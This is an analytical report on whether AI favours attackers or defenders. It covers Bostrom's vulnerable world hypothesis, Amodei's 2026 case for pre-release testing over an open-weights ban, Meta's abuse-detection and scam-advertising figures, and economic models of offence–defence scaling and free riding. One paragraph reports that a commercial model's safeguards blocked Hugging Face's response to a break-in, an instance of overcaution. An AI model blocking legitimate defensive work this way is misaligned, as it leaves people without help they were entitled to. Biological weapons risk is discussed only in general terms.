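Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve problems that need global cooperation. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

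A weapon can meet this definition by being extremely easy to make or extremely destructive. Bostrom imagines a bomb that takes a semi-skilled team of five a year to build. Some cities might be lost, but most would probably survive. If the same team could make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough to destroy civilisation. Suppose a hundred such teams try, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of success. On average one will succeed, and the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. The expected loss from the bombs would be about one city, whereas the biological agent would probably destroy civilisation.

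This is the hardest case for the argument that defenders will win because they have better AI, since the defence would have to stop every attack or make successful attacks much less deadly. Bostrom says a vulnerability closes when protective technology becomes affordable, and the world stays vulnerable permanently if no such technology is possible. He thinks general protection would require stronger global governance and extremely effective policing, including real-time surveillance of the whole world.

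He also describes partial protections that would restrict freedom far less. One is to have a small number of closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA as a service, instead of letting people buy their own machines. Those companies could refuse dangerous orders. In effect, the policy would put a few companies in charge of defence at an earlier stage of the attack, even though no single defender exists once a virus is spreading.

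Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In a 2018 reply, the Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson was sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way. He had seen no data series showing that small groups have become able to do more damage over time with guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He also worried that unlikely extreme cases make a poor basis for policy, especially since one could invent equally extreme cases in which too much government is the danger.

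Hanson's challenge is fair against anyone who claims a steady trend. It is weaker against Bostrom's argument, because a single discovery could make a weapon easy to build without any warning in the earlier data. But that possibility also makes Bostrom's hypothesis hard to test, and the hypothesis alone does little to help a developer decide whether a particular model is a black ball.

### Amodei's answer to the open letter

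Dario Amodei brought the argument into the current dispute in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, three days after the date of the open letter. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, and critics had accused Anthropic of wanting one. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that a ban on business use would do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

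He agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. He rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He wrote that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines.

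A signatory could give up the word "necessarily" without losing much, because the case for publishing a particular model needs only the weaker claim that defenders will gain more from it than attackers on the threats it makes worse. Amodei's own view also varies by threat. In January he had written in *The Adolescence of Technology* that defence had at least some hope of keeping up with AI-led attacks on computers if people invested in it properly. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) takes a similar position, describing the advantage in computer security as "not predetermined" and open to influence by how people decide to develop and deploy AI.

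A recent attack on Hugging Face shows how restricting a model can hurt defenders. According to The Indian Express's *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Hugging Face first used a commercial provider's model to respond to the break-in, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. It then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The provider of a closed model could have avoided the problem by approving Hugging Face in advance, but it would have had to know who would need help.

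Amodei argues that the ability to make a dangerous virus and the wish to kill seldom occur in the same person, because someone with that ability today probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. He fears that a capable model could guide an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months, as technical support talks a customer through a repair. The virus would then spread by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment would require people to organise quickly on a huge scale.

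Amodei thinks the best objection is that few people would carry out such an attack. An attacker might infect himself, could not easily choose his victims, and would need months of patience that most disturbed people lack. Amodei considers this weak protection, since terrorists have been patient before and one success could be enough. Attackers also need the model's advice to be correct. Homeland Security News Wire summarises an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of a 2025 laboratory study, which found that language models often gave novices incorrect advice. Better models may remove that obstacle.

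Governments are also building defences that do not depend on what AI developers publish. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a new British laboratory, with £100 million of public money, that is meant to speed up work on vaccines and prevent AI from helping people make weapons. Amodei supports this kind of work, along with air purification and early detection, but expects preventive safeguards to remain the main protection until defensive technology improves.

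The law firm Mishcon de Reya raises a different objection, that withholding weights mostly stops less capable attackers and does very little against anyone who can train or steal a model. This is a serious limitation against fraud by organised criminals or hacking by states. It matters less for Amodei's fear about biology, because he worries most about less capable attackers.

### Testing, and who benefits from it

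In its statement, Anthropic asks for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, rather than a ban. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether the model itself behaves safely. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thinks the testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree because it has its own interest in preventing biological attacks. He wants the tests to settle whether open models pose a greater risk, and he mentions research on training methods that might make open models safer.

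Testing is a sensible way to find out what a model can do for an attacker. If the model is open, testers would also have to modify it as an attacker might, as Seger and colleagues recommend. But tests before release cannot show how long a country will take to vaccinate its population, or how many companies will change the way they approve payments. The disagreement between Amodei and the signatories is largely about these things, so even excellent tests would leave part of it unresolved.

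Critics see a commercial motive. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, was among those who accused Anthropic of lobbying against Chinese competitors that threaten its closed-model business. Mishcon de Reya describes the usual complaint, that safety rules impose costs only large companies can afford. Amodei replied that a ban would protect American companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal. His exemption for small developers answers part of the complaint, though a medium-sized company with a very capable open model would still have to pay for the tests.

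Amodei's critics have interests too. Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI* points out that Zuckerberg's warnings about "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they govern, also protect Meta's work on open models. Amodei wants to stop sales of powerful chips to China, which would cost NVIDIA money. These motives are a reason to check everyone's claims, but they do not show who is right about vaccines. Shevlane and Dafoe made much of Amodei's argument six years earlier, while working at a university.

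More awkwardly for Anthropic, it has itself argued that attackers have substitutes. The Next Web reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said that the capability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers of open models defend their releases with much the same argument. It may be correct in both cases, since it depends on what other models can do. But Anthropic could not practically separate its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, which it could not have done if it had published the weights.

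## Why large platforms can defend, and how well they do

Zuckerberg's critics mostly accept that Meta is well placed to defend its own networks. Meta's published figures make its defence in practice look much better than its leaked documents do.

### How a platform catches abuse

Fraudsters need accounts, so a platform can sometimes spot them before they post anything. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 Facebook accounts, mostly created in Pakistan, that had done almost nothing. Meta believes somebody was stockpiling them for scammers to use once the accounts looked old and respectable. The accounts had appeared in bursts, and a program had apparently generated their names, in combinations that a native Hindi speaker would be very unlikely to choose. Another network, of more than 500,000 accounts and pages, ran from suspiciously few devices. These signals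 do not depend on the content of a post, so they remain useful when AI has written a convincing one.

Once an account starts posting, programs called classifiers estimate how likely each post is to break a rule. One method compares new posts with posts the company has already removed, and may recognise a removed claim even if someone reposts it with a few new words. Fortune (2020) reported that Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, was pleased with progress on this method and gave false claims about surgical face masks as an example.

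The platform's next step depends on how sure it is that a post breaks the rules. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021), Facebook's vice-president of integrity, explained that the company removed a post automatically only when it was confident. If it was less sure, it could show the post to fewer people, stop recommending the pages and groups that often carried such material, or send the post to a human reviewer. It set a high bar for automatic removal because a cruder system would also delete posts by people describing or condemning the hate speech they had suffered.

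The company then trains new classifiers on examples of what people post. VentureBeat described a Facebook system called RIO that estimated which posts, harmful and harmless, would make the best training examples for detecting hate speech. Users also adapt to avoid the filters, using sarcasm, slang, deliberate misspellings and altered photographs, which weakens Zuckerberg's claim that hate speech is not very adversarial.

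### Five conditions

A large platform can keep improving its defence in this way because it is in an unusual position. Five conditions seem to matter most:

1. The platform sees most of the attacks on it. Every public post and advertisement passes through its own computers, so it can notice that thousands of accounts share a few devices.
2. It can apply a central fix, such as blocking a fraudulent link for all its users.
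3. Attacks recur often enough to learn from. Spammers earn little from each message and so send a great many, which gives the platform plenty of examples. Fortune (2021) pointed out that AI works best when the data changes little over time, and that hate speech and disinformation do change.
4. A miss is tolerable.
5. The platform has more data and computing power than most attackers. It can test a classifier on the behaviour of a vast number of ordinary users, which a fraudster cannot observe. States that run propaganda campaigns are better equipped, so the advantage over them is smaller.

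The fourth condition is the hardest to meet outside a platform. Suppose a platform catches 99 per cent of a million abusive posts. The 10,000 it misses may do real harm, and some people may lose their savings, but the network survives. Now suppose an equally good defence faces ten attempts at a catastrophe, such as the release of an engineered virus. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.99^10, or about 90.4 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 9.6 per cent that at least one succeeds. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the defence would have to stop about 99.9 per cent of attempts.

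Real attempts would probably not be independent. If all ten attackers used the same method, a defence that stopped one would probably stop the others, and the chance of any success would be closer to 1 per cent. A failed attempt might also warn defenders, but attackers can learn from one another's failures too. Ten attempts would also be too few to confirm that the defence stops 99 per cent of attempts, whereas a platform can test its classifiers on millions of posts.

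### What the published figures measure

Meta's most impressive figures are the shares of fake accounts and spam it removes before anyone reports them. Meta's *Scam Protection Center* (2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025 the company removed 1.1 billion fake accounts from Facebook, 99.9 per cent of them before anyone had reported them. It also removed 157 million pieces of spam, 99.5 per cent of them before a report.

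According to Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023), these percentages are the share of the items Meta acted on that it found before a user reported them. The calculation leaves out anything Meta missed, so it doesn't measure the share of all abuse that Meta catches. If people post 1,000 abusive messages and a platform removes 100, of which it found 97 itself, its proactive rate is 97 per cent, though it has removed only a tenth of the abuse.

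Many fake accounts can remain even when the proactive rate is high. Meta (2026) estimated that they made up about 5 per cent of Facebook's daily active people worldwide in the quarter when its proactive rate was 99.9 per cent. The rate can also change when detection has not. Meta gives the example of spammers sharing the same malicious link in 10 million posts. If Meta finds the link before anyone reports it, the proactive rate rises during the attack and falls afterwards.

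Prevalence, the share of all views that are of violating content, is more informative, and Rosen called it the most important measure. Meta estimates it by having reviewers label a sample. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the latest figures. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits the fall to large language models, which it used to close gaps in enforcement. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16 per cent to 0.20–0.21 per cent, or about 20 views in every 10,000. Meta attributes the rise to world events.

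Prevalence measures the abuse that a platform missed, but it cannot show what share was caught, because nobody knows how many people would have seen the posts that Meta removed. If 5 views in every 10,000 are of hate speech, Meta's systems may have prevented another 5, which would be half of the potential views, or another 495, which would be 99 per cent.

According to Meta, the measure also leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, where scammers may do much of their work. It is based on the assumption that harm is proportional to views, so a view of a mild violation counts as much as a view of a severe one in the same category.

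Changes in how Meta measures prevalence can affect the results. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better training for the reviewers who label the samples, and said its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence. A difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point between two reports is therefore weak evidence that users are better or worse protected.

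The accounting firm EY examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and found them fairly stated, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). This is a good reason to trust that Meta followed its own definitions, but the proactive rate still does not measure what share of all violating content Meta caught.

Meta has more recently begun to publish its precision, the share of its removals that were correct. In the first half of 2026 this was around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, so about one removal in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Meta could catch more abuse by removing more doubtful posts, but it would also remove more innocent ones.

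### The leaked estimates on hate speech

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal obtained internal estimates from Facebook (now Meta) that come much closer to a catch rate. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* carries part of the report. In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that the company's automated systems removed posts accounting for 2 per cent of the views of hate speech that broke its rules. He thought it would be very difficult to exceed 10–20 per cent in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3–5 per cent for hate speech, and at 0.6 per cent for content that broke the rules against violence and incitement.

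Rosen replied that the story gave far too narrow a picture. Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6 per cent to over 97 per cent, and hate speech's share of views had fallen by almost half in nine months, to about 0.05 per cent. He argued against looking only at removals, since Facebook also reduced the distribution of posts it was less sure about.

Both sets of figures could be accurate, because Facebook could find 97 per cent of the hate speech it removed while removing only a small part of the hate speech posted. Rosen is right that the leaked estimates leave out reduced distribution, which also protects users, but he offered no estimate for the share of hate speech that Facebook caught. Facebook had also cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. The documents suggest that this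 partly explains the improvement in the proactive rate, since a larger share of removals counts as proactive when fewer start from a complaint.

The 3–5 per cent figure is not a reliable guide to Meta today, because language models understand context far better than the classifiers of 2021 did. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a test in which the newest models were better at detecting celebrity impersonation than both the company's existing automation and its human reviewers. Meta's detection of hate speech has probably improved a great deal too, but the improvement can't be measured from prevalence or the proactive rate.

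### Scam advertising

A platform should find advertisements easier to police than ordinary posts, because advertisers pay it and it can require them to identify themselves. Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them. Its internal documents were less reassuring. Jeff Horwitz described them in a November 2025 Reuters article, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

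Late in 2024, Meta projected that advertising for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, those with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. The 15 billion cannot be compared directly with the 159 million removals, because one advertisement can be shown to many people. Still, that is a lot of scam advertising for a company with Meta's resources.

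Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the 10 per cent estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it covered many legitimate advertisements. He said the company had later found the true figure to be lower but declined to give it, so outsiders cannot tell how far off the estimate was. David Agranovich, who directs Meta's work on disrupting threats, also called the figure misleading in The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*, and argued that scams are "bad for business" because they undermine trust.

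Stone also said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. Reports are a poor measure of fraud, however. Meta found that people often mistake the opening post of a scam for ordinary unwanted content and so may never report it. Users may also give up reporting if nothing happens. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of those reports.

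Horwitz reported that a hacker took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Canadian air force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The recruiter estimated that she and her friends reported the account more than 100 times. After about a month, a former army officer who had trusted her told her he had lost C$40,000. At least four other military colleagues lost money before Meta took the account offline. Meta declined to comment on the case.

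Some fraud also falls outside Meta's policies. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23 per cent broke its policies. The rest included advertisements for fake concert tickets and for implausible discounts on designer clothes. Better detection would not have removed them unless Meta had also changed its rules.

### Technology and incentives

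Meta's systems had flagged much of the fraudulent advertising as suspicious, so the limits of its technology can explain only part of the failure. The company banned an advertiser only if its systems calculated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud. It charged likely scammers below that threshold higher advertising rates. Stone said the higher rates were meant to make them less competitive in Meta's advertising auctions, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

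A high threshold is partly justified, because a ban can ruin an honest business. Giving more leeway to advertisers who spend more is harder to justify. According to the documents, Meta would block a small advertiser after at least eight flags for financial fraud, whereas some large ones could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

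Meta's experience in China is the best evidence on incentives, because the company's effort changed so quickly. A Reuters investigation by Horwitz and Engen Tham, published in December 2025, reported that Meta had calculated that about 19 per cent of its revenue from Chinese advertisers came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A dedicated team cut this to 9 per cent in the second half of 2024. After Zuckerberg weighed in, Meta told the team to pause its work and later disbanded it. Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent.

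Stone disputed this account too, saying that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its disbanding. According to Fortune (2025), he said Zuckerberg wanted staff to redouble their efforts against fraud everywhere, "not just from specific markets". But even if Stone is right about the motive, Meta had halved the problem within six months of assigning people to it. Some of the later rise may have come from scammers adapting, but such rapid progress shows that a lack of technology is not Meta's main obstacle.

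Meta has since promised to verify the identity of more advertisers. It aims to get 90 per cent of its advertising revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70 per cent in March. This should help, because a fraudster who has to prove his identity cannot simply open another account. But the company's consultants had found that scammers in China were already using AI to forge documents for these checks.

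Email providers have similar technical advantages to Meta's but different incentives. A large provider filters messages for all its users, and when many of them mark a message as spam, it can keep copies out of everyone else's inbox. It has less control than a social network, since it cannot close a spammer's account with another company. But spammers do not pay the provider for delivery, so it loses no revenue by blocking them. It can put doubtful messages in a spam folder, where users can recover anything it has misjudged, so it can be stricter than a company that deletes them. Claims about how much spam a filter catches need the same caution as Meta's figures, because a provider cannot directly count the spam it failed to recognise.

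Technology was a more serious obstacle to catching hate speech, at least in 2019, when Facebook's engineer doubted that its systems could catch even a fifth of it. Meta's choices also matter. In January 2025 the company decided to allow more speech and try to make fewer moderation mistakes. According to SMEX, it would keep looking for the most serious and illegal content itself, but wait for users to report less harmful content.

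Meta says the change worked. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claims that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by more than 75 per cent. Meta also said that the prevalence of most kinds of violation was largely unchanged, although Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted increases in violent content, bullying and harassment. SMEX objected that Meta had also changed how it assesses violations such as hate speech, so its figures probably do not reflect what is happening on its platforms. If a company stops counting an insult as a violation, reported prevalence can stay level while people see more insults.

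An outside report found a much larger effect on US politicians. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, threatening comments aimed at lawmakers rose from 1,800 before the change to 7,600 afterwards, and targeted expressions of hate rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000. Some of this increase could reflect angrier politics or more comments overall, though the report attributes it to Meta's decision to cut back its proactive searches for abuse. People who thought Meta had been removing too much legitimate speech may find the increase acceptable. But users had no say, because a company that controls protection for everyone can weaken it as well as strengthen it with a single decision.

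Even a determined platform cannot make attackers give up. The Russian campaign known as Doppelganger was still active in 2026, although Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that Meta was winning its arms race with states that interfere in elections. After years of pressure from defenders, the campaign's operators had moved from one large operation to a series of smaller ones. Scammers have also adapted. Meta says its detection systems helped to cut user reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities by over 80 per cent, but impostors increasingly pose as local doctors, soldiers and financial advisers, whose identities are harder for victims to check.

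Many scammers also move their victims off Meta's services before asking for money. Meta acknowledges that "no single defender sees the whole of a scam", and it exchanges information with more than 95 partners.

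## Whether defence gains when both sides grow stronger

Meta's experience is much better evidence of how a defence copes with today's attackers than of who will gain when attackers and defenders both have far better AI. In the two kinds of conflict that Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled, equal improvements on both sides help the attacker at first and the defender later.

### From gaps to full coverage

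Garfinkel and Dafoe start with a *contest success function*, a rule that takes the attacker's effort, *A*, and the defender's effort, *D*, and gives the attacker's expected success, *F*(*A*, *D*). Effort might mean money, soldiers or hours of work, and success might mean territory captured or computers broken into. Raising *A* and *D* together at a fixed ratio, such as one to one, shows which side benefits from growth. Growth favours the attacker if *F* rises and the defender if *F* falls. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it *offensive-then-defensive scaling* when *F* rises and then falls.

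In their model of an invasion, the defender doesn't know where the attacker will cross the border, so he spreads his army evenly along it. The attacker can mass his forces at a few points. He needs to, because soldiers behind cover have an advantage over soldiers advancing towards them. By a common rule of thumb, the attacker needs three times the defender's force at the point of attack. But only so many soldiers can fight effectively in one place before they get in one another's way and become an easy target for artillery.

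Garfinkel and Dafoe plot an example with ten possible crossing points, where the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through. One unit is the largest force that can usefully fight at one point. If each army has one unit, the defender has 0.1 units at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to a single point, loses 0.2 units there, and gets 0.8 across. With two or three units each, their formula gives 1.2 units across. With four, that falls to 0.8. With five, nothing gets across, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot usefully bring more than one unit against it.

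This model leaves out reinforcements and treats every crossing point as equally easy to defend. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the basic mechanism still held when they relaxed these assumptions, and a 1991 model of ground combat with several dozen parameters had already produced the same pattern. They illustrate it with the Normandy landings. The Allies misled the Germans about where they would land, so the German army had to spread out across many plausible landing sites. With much larger armies on both sides, Germany could have defended each site more comfortably.

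Similar logic applies to software flaws. A *zero day* is a flaw that an attacker has found but the software's makers and users do not know about. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The attacker can then expect to have *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N* zero days.

The following figures are this report's own illustration, but they agree with that formula when both sides make the same effort. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. On average, the attacker finds *N* × *p* flaws and the defender has missed a share 1 − *p* of them, so *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) remain usable. With 100 flaws, 9 are usable when *p* is 0.1, because the attacker finds only 10 and the defender has missed 9 of them. The number rises to 25 when *p*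 is 0.5. It falls back to 9 when *p* is 0.9, because the attacker finds 90 but the defender has fixed 81 of them. Better AI on both sides therefore makes the system less safe until each side can find half the flaws, and safer after that.

The formula does not show which half of the curve a real system is on. Eric Rescorla argued in a computer security journal in 2005 that attackers have seldom found the same flaws as defenders, so searching for flaws barely reduces the attackers' supply. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result when effort is low. If each side finds one flaw in a hundred, the defender removes only about 1 per cent of what the attacker finds. Rescorla's argument may therefore be right when searching is slow and manual but wrong once AI can read all of a company's code in a night.

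The model also assumes that the two sides search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may find more of the same flaws than people working in their own ways, which would help the defender, since a flaw that both sides find is not a zero day. This is a reasonable argument for open models, though their supporters have not emphasised it. If an attacker and a hospital's software supplier run the same downloadable model on the same program, they will probably find many of the same flaws. But the supplier benefits only if it runs the model early enough to fix the flaws before the attacker uses them.

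Two other assumptions matter in practice. One is that the number of flaws found grows in proportion to effort until none remain, and the other is that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds even when effort brings diminishing returns, but that defence has a decisive long-run advantage only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. AI that writes a lot of code quickly may increase the number of flaws as well as the number found.

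### Conflicts without a finite number of gaps

Garfinkel and Dafoe trace both results to four conditions. A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there. With enough effort, the defender can cover every point. At lower levels of effort, the attacker can find a point that is weakly defended. The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and does appreciable damage if it succeeds at any point. Together these conditions are enough to produce the pattern, though it might also arise without them.

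Missile defence probably fails to meet the condition about covering every point. Suppose a warship fires interceptors at incoming missiles, and each interceptor has a chance *P* of destroying its target. If the ship spreads *D* interceptors evenly over *A* missiles, the expected number of hits is *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*), where *Q* is the chance that a missile hits the ship if no interceptor destroys it. If *P* is 0.9, *Q* is 1 and the ship has one interceptor for each missile, then on average 1 missile in an attack of 10 hits the ship, and 10 in an attack of 100. The number of hits keeps growing as long as missiles and interceptors increase in the same proportion. The ship could prevent this only by surrounding itself with a wall of interceptors, which would get in one another's way and destroy one another.

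Filtering scam messages is more like missile defence than like repairing software. Fixing a flaw leaves attackers with one fewer to use, but blocking a message does not reduce the number a fraudster can still send. If a filter stops 99 per cent of scam messages and fraudsters send ten times as many, ten times as many get through, even if the filter's owner buys ten times as much computing power to check them all. To keep the number getting through constant, the owner has to raise the share stopped to 99.9 per cent. Better AI might well achieve that, but only by judging each message more accurately, and fraudsters will be using AI to make that harder.

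Garfinkel and Dafoe leave two cases for future work: phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into giving away passwords or money, and attacks with pathogens. Their result therefore does not directly support the view that stronger AI will favour defence against fraud or engineered disease. Disease fits their model poorly in at least two ways. Defenders cannot easily cover every point, because nearly everyone would need protection that works against whatever virus the attacker makes. The model also has a single round in which each side applies all its effort at once, whereas an epidemic may grow for months while defenders are still preparing. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not explored this in depth.

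Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) explain in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* that the reasoning applies to growth in the quantity of something both sides already have, such as soldiers or known flaws. A new kind of weapon is harder to analyse because it usually calls for new tactics, which attackers and defenders discover by trial and error. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that AI might affect the balance most through new kinds of weapon.

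### When defenders find flaws but do not fix them

The model of software flaws treats everyone with an interest in repairing the software as a single defender, including the maker, its customers and independent researchers. It assumes that a flaw stops mattering as soon as any of them finds it. This is reasonable for a website, but not for a program that thousands of organisations each have to update.

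The illustration with 100 flaws can allow for this. If *u* is the share of found flaws that defenders fix, the number left for the attacker is *N* × *p* × (1 − *u* × *p*). If *u* is instead the share of computers on which somebody installs a given fix, the formula gives the average number of usable flaws per computer.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | All found flaws fixed | 80 per cent fixed | Half fixed |
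|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

The share of the flaws they find that defenders fix, *u*, makes hardly any difference when both sides are poor at finding flaws, but it decides the outcome when both are excellent. The number of usable flaws peaks when *p*, each side's chance of finding a given flaw, reaches 1/(2*u*). The peak comes at 0.5 if defenders fix everything they find and at 0.625 if they fix 80 per cent. If they fix half or less, the formula puts the peak at 1 or above. Because *p* cannot exceed 1, the number of usable flaws then keeps rising as AI improves on both sides, which helps the attacker.

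Even a defender with better AI than the attacker's is limited by how many flaws get fixed. Suppose that out of 100 flaws, the attacker finds half and the defender finds 90 per cent. The attacker has 5 usable flaws if defenders fix everything they find, but 27.5 if they fix only half. Even if the defender found every flaw, fixing half would leave the attacker 25. The share of flaws removed is the share found multiplied by the share of those fixed, so doubling either has the same effect. A defender who already finds nearly everything can improve much only by fixing more.

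AI might raise *u* as well as *p*, by writing repairs, testing that they do not break anything, and installing them. Zuckerberg predicts that AI will help to update every system, which implies that *u* will be high. He could be right about software whose maker can send out repairs automatically, but he is less likely to be right about a hospital machine that nobody dares to restart. The true share varies between products and owners, so it can only be found by measurement, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's favourable long-run result depends on it.

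### How protection adds up across many defenders

Whether one careless owner matters to anyone else depends on how the separate efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian uses a city's walls to compare three possibilities that another economist, Jack Hirshleifer, had analysed in 1983. Protection depends on *total effort* if the strength of a single wall comes from the combined work of all its builders. It depends on the *weakest link* if each builder is responsible for one stretch and the enemy will climb over the lowest. It depends on the *best shot* if the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

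Each defender in Varian's model benefits if the defence holds, and must supply his own effort. He adds effort until the benefit to him of a little more would no longer justify it. He ignores the benefit to the others, who may be able to rely on his work without doing any of their own, which economists call free riding.

Under total effort, the defender with the highest ratio of benefit to cost provides all the protection, and everyone else free rides. He wants the most protection, so once he has provided it, the others already have as much as they would have paid for. Suppose fifty companies use the same free software, and an expert review of its code would cost £100,000 and save each of them £10,000. The review is worth £500,000 to the companies together, but none of them will buy it alone. Varian shows that with identical defenders, the total amount of effort stays the same as more of them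 join, although the amount that would be best for the group keeps rising.

The best-shot case has the same incentives. If several laboratories could each develop a treatment that everyone could then use, only the one with the most to gain relative to its costs will develop it, and it will put in less effort than the others would like. In Varian's model, that laboratory may not be the one that could do the work most cheaply.

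Free riding is harder under the weakest link, because nobody can rely on a neighbour's effort to make up for their own lack of it. Nobody gains by doing more than the least careful defender, so the defender with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the standard for everyone. If all the defenders are alike, they may reach the level of effort that is best for the group, but they may also get stuck at a lower one, with each waiting for the others to do more. Real defenders are seldom alike, and as more of them join, the chance grows that one has very high costs or very little to lose, which makes the whole system less reliable. Under total effort, adding defenders with varied costs makes the system more reliable, because one of the newcomers may protect it at unusually low cost.

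These cases favour different ways of distributing AI. If protection depends on the best shot, the most capable defender needs an excellent model and a reason to use it. Giving a few chosen laboratories or software companies early access could achieve this, and giving the same model to thousands of clinics would add little. If protection depends on the weakest link, the clinics matter most. This supports wide access, because cheap, widely available models may lower the cost of defence for the people who now do least. But a cheaper model does not help a clinic that has nobody to run it, and that clinic's weak defence would then limit everyone's protection.

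The best legal remedy also depends on how the parties' efforts combine. Varian finds that under total effort, a court can get the right result by making the party who can prevent failure most cheaply pay for the others' losses. Under the weakest link, this rule backfires because the system needs care from everyone, and parties who are fully compensated have no reason to be careful. Courts then do better to set a standard of care and make only those who fell short of it pay. A law that made one large software company pay for every successful attack might therefore lead it to improve its code but make its customers slower to install patches.

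Independent defenders can also be weak as a group even when each is good. Suppose 1,000 operators, such as clinics or small power companies, each keep an attacker out with probability 0.99. If their chances are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, so the attacker will almost certainly get into at least one. On average, though, the attacker will get into only 10 of the 1,000.

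Which of these numbers matters depends on whether the harm spreads. If a fraudster steals from ten clinics, the other 990 lose nothing, and 1 per cent is the right figure. If a malicious program can copy itself from one clinic to all the rest, 0.00004 is closer to the right figure. Suppose better AI halves each operator's chance of failure, to 0.5 per cent. The fraudster's victims fall from ten to five, but the chance that no operator lets the malicious program in is still below 1 per cent. Raising that chance to 99 per cent would require each operator to fail only about once in 100,000 attempts.

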